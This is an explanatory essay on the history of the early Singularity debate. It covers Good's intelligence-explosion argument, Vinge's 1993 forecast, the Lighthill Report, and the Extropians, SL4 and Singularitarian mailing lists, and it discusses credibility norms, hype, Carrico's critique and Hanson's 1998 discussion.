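# Credibility and hype in the early debate about rapid AI progress and the Singularity

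## The early Singularity debate and where it took place

The Singularity is the supposed point at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for present models of the future, though the word has several senses. From the early 1990s, programmers, academics, science-fiction writers and enthusiasts argued over whether such a point was coming and how soon, first on mailing lists and later on blogs. Much of the argument was about whom to believe and on what grounds, because the event lay years or decades off, if it was coming at all, and nobody could settle the matter by observation. The early debate ran roughly from 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published a widely read essay on the Singularity, to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

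### Good's argument and Vinge's forecast

The central idea is older than the lists. The British mathematician Irving John Good published it in 1965, while holding research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

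The last step, to runaway improvement, assumes that gains don't shrink too quickly from one generation of machines to the next, a premise that Good's short statement leaves out. If each new machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first one, and progress would level off. People could reasonably disagree about whether the premise holds.

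In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". No one built one by then, but his prediction about the design was more accurate, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks.

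*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The two timelines differ slightly, since the thirty years ended in March 2023 but the range he gave extends to the end of 2030.

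Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and reach it, large networks might reach it together with their users, interfaces with computers might become so close that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date largely on the steady improvement of computers over the preceding decades. He used an analogy to explain how fast change would then come. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would have a similar advantage over people.

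The hardware argument was shakier than the smooth trend made it seem, and Vinge himself supplied the evidence. He described an August 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines, where a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority thought parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The two minority estimates differ by a factor of ten million. If computer power doubles every two years, closing that gap takes about 46 years, longer than the time from the symposium to 2030.

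Vinge did at least describe what would happen if the Singularity never came. If the pessimists about neurons were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would have automated the design work needed for further improvement. Engineers would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

### Why claims about AI met suspicion

Vinge gave calendar years partly in response to a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, with the predicted event always about as far off as before.

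Platt had a good deal of history to draw on. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and the council published his survey with comments from other researchers in a volume usually known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found some respectable work on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. In his judgement, enormous sums spent on machine translation had produced very little useful result, and money spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech had been wasted.

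He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to arrange a set of items grows far faster than the set itself. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. A program that solved toy problems by searching through possibilities could therefore fail completely on realistic ones, and a faster computer would barely help.

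Lighthill also quoted letters from scientists he called able and respected, who wrote that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them, though Good is among the people he thanked for help. He advised comparing the field's past predictions with its performance before believing new ones.

The survey badly damaged AI in Britain. An overview published with the text describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade.

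John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he objected that Lighthill had overlooked AI's main scientific business, the study of how problem solving works whether a person or a machine does it. But he conceded much of the charge about predictions. Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published forecasts of what computers would achieve and by when, and the schemes had not worked as hoped. McCarthy asked such inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which a researcher gets a computer to do something new and reports it without a coherent account of how the program works.

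Funding collapses of this sort got the name "AI winter" in 1984, at a public debate at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes a pattern in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. It dates the two major winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The second began with the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the main programming language of AI research. Vinge gave his paper in 1993, the last year of the second winter.

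So a listener in 1993 had good reason to discount a confident date for machine intelligence, but the same history gave much weaker grounds for calling it impossible. Lighthill thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", and machines now read handwriting routinely.

### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropians list was the first regular home of the debate. Extropians wanted to overcome human limits, including death, through science, technology and reason. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, wrote in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list* (More, 2000) that it had run continuously since 1991. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996), the list's manager reposted the welcome message for new subscribers, which gives a fair picture of the membership. The message lists shared interests including life extension,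 cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and space colonisation, and says that many subscribers call themselves libertarians.

One rule in that message was that the list existed to share new information and techniques, "not as a forum for debating the basics". Anyone arguing for socialised medicine or for a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then met with silence. People who found the outlook repellent had little reason to stay, so the remaining members' agreement that the future would be spectacular is weak evidence that it would be.

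The rule did not protect timetables from criticism. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a newcomer to the list and later the best-known writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed a leaflet to introduce outsiders to the Singularity. He suggested the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough" and said he included the year "to emphasize immediate importance". The programmer Hal Finney, a committed Extropian whose account of the philosophy was part of the welcome message, criticized the outline point by point.

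In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Finney (1996) allowed that the date might have dramatic impact but thought it was very uncertain. He wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s and that progress had been almost non-existent. Uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, would in his view need breakthroughs in very many areas. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in nanotechnology, because the hoped-for assembler, a tool that builds things atom by atom, is very hard to make without already having one. Finney concluded that nobody could yet lay out a timeline "with any degree of accuracy", but he still called the outline a plausible big picture of human history.

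Finney shared almost every hope that the leaflet was meant to spread, so hostility to the idea cannot explain his doubts. His post also shows how the field looked to a well-informed sympathiser three years after Vinge's forecast. His judgement about dates has aged better than his judgement about AI progress. History did not end by the close of 2025, but it would be absurd to call the progress in AI since his post "almost non-existent".

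By the end of the decade, some members had tired of the list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised it as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock" but relayed recurring complaints that members talked too little about what to do now, that none of those talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. Members also disagreed about which subjects belonged on the list. In a November 2000 quarrel over posts about mysticism and astrology, More agreed with Yudkowsky that clear pseudoscience was out of place but thought his idea of acceptable subjects was too narrow.

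Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Around 2001 he created SL4, a mailing list with stricter moderation. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said that advanced topics were preferred to the basics. According to the history on LessWrong, the site he later founded, he was often frustrated on SL4 by correspondents who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried unsuccessfully to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

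The Singularity Summits moved the debate from mailing lists to lecture halls. The Institute founded the conference in 2006 with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of the best-selling *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029. The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University. The press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006) lists Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, among the speakers. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* run to 2012 and include doubters such as the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil in 2008.

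In December 2012 the Institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University, a private teaching venture that Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. The following month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2013), researchers consulted about the choice said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The Institute deliberately chose a bland name and planned to concentrate on technical research.

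Meanwhile, much of the argument had moved to blogs whose stated subject was reasoning. Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson as its main authors. Hanson, an economist, had already organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a 1998 exchange between Vinge and thirteen invited commentators. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) gives the theme of Overcoming Bias as moving one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community site where readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* notes that some of the first users came from SL4 and that the site drew more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak.

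### Credibility norms

A credibility norm is a standard a community uses to decide how far to believe a claim or a speaker. For example, a homeowner who asks a roofer for the addresses of earlier jobs before paying a deposit is applying the norm that a tradesman's promises should be believed as far as past work supports them. The homeowner can then judge the roofer without learning roofing. But the norm also leads to mistakes, because a skilled roofer in the first month of business has no addresses to give, and a careless one can leave out the roofs that failed.

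People in the Singularity debate relied on several such standards, often without naming them. Platt and Lighthill applied the homeowner's test when they asked how earlier predictions about AI had turned out. Vinge made his claim precise enough to judge by replacing "thirty years" with 2005 and 2030. Finney's reply to the leaflet was about the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence for a startling claim and how much is enough. People also disagreed about whether to reason from similar past cases or from the supposed mechanism, and about how much weight to give a degree, a famous supporter or a journal article. Some participants wanted forecasters to bet money on their dates, and others asked for demonstrations that outsiders could check.

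The standards sometimes conflict. The Science Research Council chose Lighthill because he came from outside AI and had broad research experience, and he held one of the most famous chairs in Cambridge. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had not grasped what the field was trying to do. Even before looking at any programs, people will lean towards Lighthill if they value independence most, or towards McCarthy if they value knowledge of the subject most.

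## Enthusiasm and hype

When Finney criticised the 1996 leaflet, he and Yudkowsky both hoped for the future it described, but they disagreed about whether anyone could justify the date. Excitement is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because people get excited about claims with excellent evidence as well as about hype.

Hype is promotion that raises confidence in a claim beyond what the evidence supports at the time. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of battery will reach the shops within five years. If the maker's brochure leads a typical reader to think the chance is 60 per cent, the brochure is hype, whether or not the battery ever goes on sale.

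A true claim can therefore be hype. In the summer of 1996, someone could have published a pamphlet claiming that a computer would certainly beat the world chess champion within a year, with the chess-playing computers in science-fiction films as the only evidence. The claim would have been correct, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997. But films are not evidence about real chess programs, so readers who believed the pamphlet would have been right only by luck.

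A false claim can also be free of hype. In the mid-1990s most cosmologists thought the expansion of the universe was slowing down, because gravity pulls matter together. In 1998 astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that it is speeding up. The cosmologists had made an honest error, since what they knew about gravity supported their view.

Unlike hype, fraud requires a deliberate falsehood. The company Theranos said it could run many medical tests on a single drop of blood. Some writers call its claims hype, but the philosopher Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, thinks fraud is the better word because the company made up what its technology could do. Hype can occur even when the research is sound and nobody lies. In 2016 the Washington Post reported that Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk.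 The trial had only eighteen patients and tested the procedure's safety, not its effectiveness. The article included both facts, and the lead researcher warned against overselling the results. Intemann argues that the headline and the moving stories would still lead ordinary readers to conclude that the treatment worked. The coverage also stressed safety, although six patients had serious adverse effects.

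The writer Gemma Milne, quoted in LSE's *How do we navigate through hype in the media* (2020), similarly thinks that publishers use hype to catch people's attention rather than trick them. By this standard, Yudkowsky's proposed leaflet was hype, although there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. He put a year in the title for emphasis, when nobody had evidence to support a specific year.

Enthusiasm is a feeling about an outcome, and people can have it whatever they think the odds are. A person can be thrilled by a one-in-twenty chance of living for a thousand years and still describe the odds accurately. Some writers use "hype" for the feeling itself. Clearer Thinking, for example, defines it roughly as how "cool" or "exciting" people find a thing. That definition may be useful for studying fashions, but it would also count Finney's hopes as hype.

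Correct claims are hardest to tell from hype when they are made early, because at first both sound wildly overconfident to most listeners. Vinge will have been right if machines surpass human intelligence by 2030, but whether his prediction was justified in 1993 depends on what people knew then. The estimates of the brain's power that he reported differed far too much to support a 25-year range of dates. To his credit, he published those estimates, so readers could discount his dates accordingly.

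Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risks "alarmism". This division is awkward for the Singularity because people expect the same machine to cure every disease or to wipe out humanity, so anyone who exaggerates its power exaggerates both the benefits and the risks. It is simpler to count exaggerated warnings as hype too.

Intemann also argues that calling something hype involves a value judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of mice in a control group were deteriorating. The mice's plastic cages and bottles were leaching the chemical BPA because someone had washed them with the wrong detergent. Hunt campaigned against BPA, which manufacturers used in baby bottles, while the evidence that it harmed people was still weak. Industry representatives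 called the campaign alarmist. Intemann thinks people can reasonably defend Hunt if they accept a lower standard of evidence when children's health is at stake.

Value judgements matter less if speakers separate how likely an outcome is from how much is at stake. A campaigner can say that a chemical is probably harmless but that manufacturers should still remove it from baby bottles, because the change is cheap and the possible harm is serious. Likewise, someone who gives the Singularity a 5 per cent chance this century can argue for preparing without pretending it is likely.

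### The Singularitarians

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started the Singularitarian mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, so enthusiasm was nearly a requirement for joining. He wrote in the charter that the list was "not for futuristic debate, argument, or discussion of the Singularity proper". He excluded philosophy, ethics, the question of whether a future was desirable in principle, and anything else that did not bear on an immediate choice. Most posts were to be announcements, such as a new project or an offer of web space. Members could post opinion articles, but the charter allowed only one round of response and reply. Anyone who wanted to continue arguing had to move to the Extropians list or post a counter-article of equal quality at least a week after the first.

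Yudkowsky vetted every member. He wanted people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and said the standards depended on supply and demand. There were plenty of clever Singularitarians and few rich ones, so he would relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

There are good reasons to run a list like this. A team working on a project cannot keep reopening the question of whether to do it, and people who wanted to argue about that could still do so on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky also allowed some criticism. Members could use the subject tag RATN to point out an error of logic or fact in someone's post, preferably naming the fallacy. But they could use it only on what people posted, and whether the Singularity was likely or desirable was off the agenda.

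Yudkowsky had chosen the list's members partly for their dedication to the Singularity. This matters most for what the charter called votes, in which a member could poll the list and, with at least 80 per cent support, report what "Singularitarians" thought. An outsider should give such a result almost no weight as evidence about the Singularity.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make the Singularity more likely. An earlier definition, written by someone else, described a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky gave rough scores for activism: 25 per cent for helping when a chance came up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for full-scale planning. Singularitarians could disagree about what the Singularity would be like, since he thought such beliefs shouldn't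 make much difference to what they did.

The *Principles* contain some of the most extravagant hopes of the early debate. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky described endless growth for every human being and wrote that he was working to end poverty, cruelty and death permanently. In the same section he accepted that this future might be unattainable and that superintelligences might break people up "into spare atoms". He wrote that the good outcome "can never be a promise". Because he stated these doubts, his enthusiasm is less misleading than the leaflet's title.

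Yudkowsky saw that the cause could attract fanatics, and promised not to be a "stupid" one. He said he would keep his sense of humour and never excuse cloudy thinking because it served the cause. But this safeguard depends on believers being able to notice when they are being stupid. He partly admitted this when he wrote that the commitment alone was not enough.

Another principle, "Nonsuppression", was that members should not try to stop one another's technologies. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it, partly because he thought fear of one technology would spread to the others, including AI. He still described the danger openly. But a group that expects public alarm to hurt its own projects has a motive to play down risks, which gives outsiders a reason to be cautious about its members' reassurances.

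### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels gave the community a way to rank people by how well they coped with strange ideas. "Future shock" is the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. A person's shock level is the highest level of technology they can consider without fear, awe or blind enthusiasm.

| Level | What a person can consider calmly | Typical people |
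|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday modern life | The average person |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, an economy run over the internet | Programmers and early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering, interstellar travel | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

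The mailing list SL4 took its name from the top level of Yudkowsky's scale. He meant the scale partly as practical advice for explaining ideas. Someone who finds virtual reality unsettling may be ready to hear about medical immortality, one level up, but a lecture on uploading will probably just frighten them.

The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. It said readers had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". It also said that it was not endorsing any level as correct, and that careful wording could move people up the scale.

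Readers soon began using the scale to describe what fascinated people. In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list suggested that Extropians and New Agers both had high shock levels, but that New Agers lacked the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person, so New Agers were at about "SL -3", because pyramids could still impress them. He complained that "just about everyone" used the levels to describe fascination instead, but thought he should probably accept this and revise the document one day.

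A high score originally indicated composure, and excitement counted against it, but in the popular meaning it indicates excitement. Neither composure nor excitement shows that a person knows anything about the technology. One member might give uploading a 90 per cent chance by 2030 and another 2 per cent, but both are at SL3 if they can discuss it calmly. Finney was comfortable with uploading and nanotechnology but still thought the leaflet's timeline was unjustified.

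People can get used to an idea just by meeting it every day. A subscriber who read about nanotechnology every morning for a year would find it ordinary even if nobody had made any progress. This calm is easy to mistake for knowledge because the two often grow together, as when medical students get used to the sight of blood while they learn medicine. A Singularitarian could also use the scale to dismiss critics, by putting an objection down to the critic's low shock level instead of answering it. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky described Luddites, people who want to suppress technology, as "people with Shock Level Negative Two".

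Yudkowsky later warned against the cruder version of this mistake in *Eutopia is Scary*, where he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs. He had known for years that some of his readers read him for the thrill. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better, he directed those who were "just in it for the future shock" to the sections they would probably enjoy.

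### How hype arises without dishonesty

AI researchers had noticed long before the Extropians that people can mislead themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". He thought that exploring weird ideas was the only way to make progress, but he complained that AI researchers had become undisciplined in their claims.

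McDermott called one bad habit "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program to help remember what it does, and a wishful one describes what the programmer hopes it will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the research is supposed to establish. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince oneself, or anybody else, that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The program runs the same way under either name, so if it seems less intelligent after the change, some of its apparent intelligence came from the name.

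The programming writer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine recommends McDermott's paper to everyone who programs a new way to solve a problem. She highlights another practice it criticizes, in which a researcher builds version I of a program, lists its faults, and then acts as though describing version II were the same as writing it. Other people may then avoid the problem because they think someone has solved it. McDermott admitted that he made these mistakes himself, which suggests that people who promote their work this way are often the first to believe the hype.

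Ireson-Paine, writing 33 years after McDermott, added that programs would never understand natural language, at least not as people do. McDermott's argument doesn't support that prediction, because renaming a program doesn't show what later programs will be able to do. Computers now hold long conversations in ordinary English. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post named after McDermott's phrase, draws on the AI researcher Philip Agre to discuss the opposite danger. Some new methods are technically valuable but look like nothing new, while others have a nice story and little use. A reader who ignores every grand name will avoid the less useful methods but may also miss valuable ones.

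Public promises about a technology can affect whether they come true. This effect is the main subject of the sociology of expectations, which studies how people produce and circulate ideas about future technology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on expectations for their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when investment must continue although nobody has shown that the product is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, likewise treat expectations as guiding research, making it seem legitimate and attracting money.

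Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers say a technology will be possible, and a funding body finds the promise credible enough to pay for a programme. The programme attracts more researchers, and rival firms or governments join in because they fear being left behind. By then the promise has become a target, and people have to explain themselves if they miss it. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, worked partly this way. Chip makers and their suppliers planned around the expected doubling, which helped to bring it about.

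In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, van Lente points out that much anticipation in science and technology happens informally, well beyond official foresight studies. The Singularitarian list was an open attempt to start this process from nothing. Its first priority was to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, so that enthusiasts could meet people with money.

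These findings complicate the definition of hype, because a promise that seems unjustified today may become reasonable once investors believe it. A promoter can deal with this honestly by stating the condition, as in "We could build this in ten years with a billion dollars". An investor can assess that claim, whereas "this will exist in ten years" leaves out the most important assumption. Some results cannot be achieved even with funding, as Lighthill's verdict on machine translation showed. Brown describes people who work in biotechnology as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment".

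### Carrico's critique and the replies

Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, thought Singularity talk had a deeper problem than exaggerated dates. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), Carrico argued that "superlative" technology talk gives technological names to three traditional attributes of God. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes "supercapacitation" (greatly enhanced abilities, above all a much longer life), and omnibenevolence becomes "superabundance" (material plenty for everyone).

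Each of these also gets its plausibility from an ordinary counterpart: superintelligence from science, supercapacitation from health care, and superabundance from public investment and private enterprise. In Carrico's view, all the substance comes from the ordinary work and the passion from the religious ideas. Talk of "technology" in general distracts people from the political work of deciding who benefits from particular technologies. Carrico called the most committed believers a "Robot Cult".

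This is a plausible account of one way that confidence can exceed the evidence. A writer presents a genuine medical advance as a step towards living for ever, and the reader's trust in the advance carries over to a claim that it does not support.

Despite the insult, a commenter called "Utilitarian" responded to Carrico's views in ten points and conceded several. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality and an economy without scarcity were radically unlikely, that some AI entrepreneurs had made extreme claims about the near future and had been "visibly miscalibrated for years", and that many transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream doubts. But Utilitarian had already adjusted for the history of AI and the mixed opinions of computer scientists, and saw no reason to adjust further without a new argument. Utilitarian pointed out that people have similar motives for taking homeopathic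 remedies and antibiotics, though only antibiotics work, so "analysis of substance seems unavoidable".

Another commenter called the believers' technological projections "extremely, extremely dubious". Utilitarian asked for a number, but the commenter thought one would only give a false sense of precision and offered an anecdote instead. Recalling an SL4 post from memory, the commenter said that a man then close to the Singularity Institute had claimed he almost destroyed the world at Christmas by trying to code an AI. The commenter put the chance of such an accident at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about the lone amateur but thought that a serious non-profit project was more plausible.

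The critic and Utilitarian disagreed about whether the movement was a cult. The critic argued that nobody inside it could analyse its claims impartially, and quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader cannot be challenged. Utilitarian answered that the movement had no single leader, and that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others criticised one another's ideas. Utilitarian also wrote that the Singularity Institute had a substantial chance of success only if it attracted a large share of the world's best relevant talent. The critic said this sounded like "cultspeak".

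An anonymous commenter made the best objection to Carrico's preference for present needs, arguing that present choices often depend on forecasts. If today's five-year-olds have a substantial chance of living for a thousand years and today's fifty-year-olds do not, that is a reason to spend more on saving the children. Carrico agreed that foresight and models are needed, but wanted them to start from current problems and reflect the variety of people affected.

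Carrico's critique helps explain why these ideas appeal to people, but it is much less useful for estimating whether they are true. Engineers may be able to build a superintelligent machine even if some people want one for quasi-religious reasons.

### Criti-hype and the companies

Critics can also spread hype. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but recasts the promised benefits as dangers. For example, a company may claim that its product will transform society, and a critic may warn that the change will be terrible, without either of them checking whether the product is that powerful.

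In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. Doctorow mocks this as a "mind-control ray" and thinks critics who warn of Meta's power over people's minds are repeating its sales pitch. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that critical researchers prefer to study the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, rather than those doing harm now.

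Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an interview with Vinsel, applies the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe. The argument is that a product that might destroy the world must be very impressive. This may well explain why some executives are happy to repeat such warnings, but not where the warnings came from. The Singularity Institute was a new non-profit with no product to sell when Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* about people becoming spare atoms. He did want donations and recruits, so he still had incentives. A seller's motive also doesn't make a warning false. A sensible reader will ask whether the critic has evidence from outside the company, such as independent tests.

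Some critics of the industry think the argument about hype misses the point. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, written in the mid-2020s, Blix and Glimmer call it "dangerously inadequate" to treat AI as a bubble, a con or a scam. They point to visas that officials revoked because AI tools had flagged someone's speech, and to an unfolding crisis over jobs. A tool can do this kind of harm while falling far short of its makers' promises, so showing that a chief executive has exaggerated doesn't show that the technology is unimportant.

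The people making claims about AI have changed a great deal since 1999, when members of the Extropians list often complained that nobody had the resources to do anything. Hendrix introduced *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype*, a 2026 discussion with researchers who study hype, by saying that AI hype was "everywhere" and pointing to the promises of the chief executives of the world's biggest companies. Exaggerating could win a mailing-list enthusiast some admiration and perhaps a donor, but an executive who exaggerates can immediately raise the value of a company, long before anyone can check the forecast.

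The internet boom shows how far hype can go. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy*, annual venture capital investment rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $90 billion in 2000. Much of it went to start-ups with no profits or revenue, and often no clear business model. The NASDAQ share index rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000. Then investors realised that the companies were not profitable enough, interest rates went up, and the market crashed. The enthusiasts were right that the internet would change commerce, but many people still lost money because this was poor evidence for the value of any particular company.

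Commercial claims about AI are in some ways easier to check than predictions of the Singularity were in 1999, because customers who use a system soon find out whether it can do the work. Companies can also face lawsuits if they deceive investors. But customers can't test an unreleased system or a prediction about what a company's products will do in five years. The company may have evidence for such claims that outsiders cannot see, but it also has a strong financial reason to exaggerate. Outsiders should therefore treat these claims with more suspicion than claims about a product they can try.

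## Stating the claim precisely enough to judge

People can compare a claim with the evidence only if they know what the claim means. An engineer can test a builder's claim that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, but "this bridge is strong" is too vague to test. Precision is therefore a credibility norm, and speakers should say what will happen, by when, and what would count as being wrong. Precise claims are usually less likely to be true than vague ones because they can be wrong in more ways, but listeners can find out whether they are wrong.

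In September 1998 Robin Hanson tried to hold the Singularity to this standard. He soon admitted that his format had failed, but the attempt showed many of the ways people were talking past one another.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson thought that people had discussed the Singularity thousands of times but had rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He focused on Vinge's version and invited 34 people to comment on it. His introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all 34, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology. Thirteen people sent comments, but none of these six did.

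The thirteen included Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Hanson himself and the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Most of them already took superhuman intelligence seriously. Vinge noticed that they mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas the critics he had met before usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. The discussion is therefore a good guide to what sympathisers disagreed about, but a poor guide to what AI researchers or economists in general believed.

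Vinge replied to each comment. Then, from 6 September, he and the commentators argued for two weeks on the Extropians list, where anyone could join in. Hanson posted both as editor and as a participant, and tried to say in each post which role he was playing. In his opening message as editor, *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked people to make clear what claims they were debating before they got far into the debate. He also wanted evidence and analysis instead of declarations of belief.

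### What people meant by "Singularity"

Bostrom's comment distinguished three claims that people called "the Singularity." The Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on three more versions from the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg.

| Sense | Who distinguished it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verticality | Bostrom | Technological progress becomes extremely fast |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom | Someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's |
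| Unpredictability | Bostrom | People before the event cannot know what the world will be like after it |
| Transcension | Sandberg | People change, by augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable |
| Inflexion Point | Sandberg | Progress, which follows an S-shaped curve, stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Prediction Horizon, or Wall | Sandberg | Events become too strange for people to predict or understand |

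Bostrom thought that Vinge believed in Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability together, but he could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition of the Singularity. A machine could outthink every human scientist in 2040 while the economy still grew at only 5 per cent a year and 2041 turned out roughly as forecasters had predicted in 2039. Superintelligence would then have arrived without the other two. As Bostrom said, whether to call this the Singularity is a purely verbal question. But people who hadn't settled it could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Vinge had been right.

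The Inflexion Point conflicts with the popular picture of runaway change, because growth on an S-shaped curve is fastest at the midpoint and slows afterwards. The Prediction Horizon differs from person to person. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, thought that most people could already no longer follow technical change, and that for them the Singularity had arrived.

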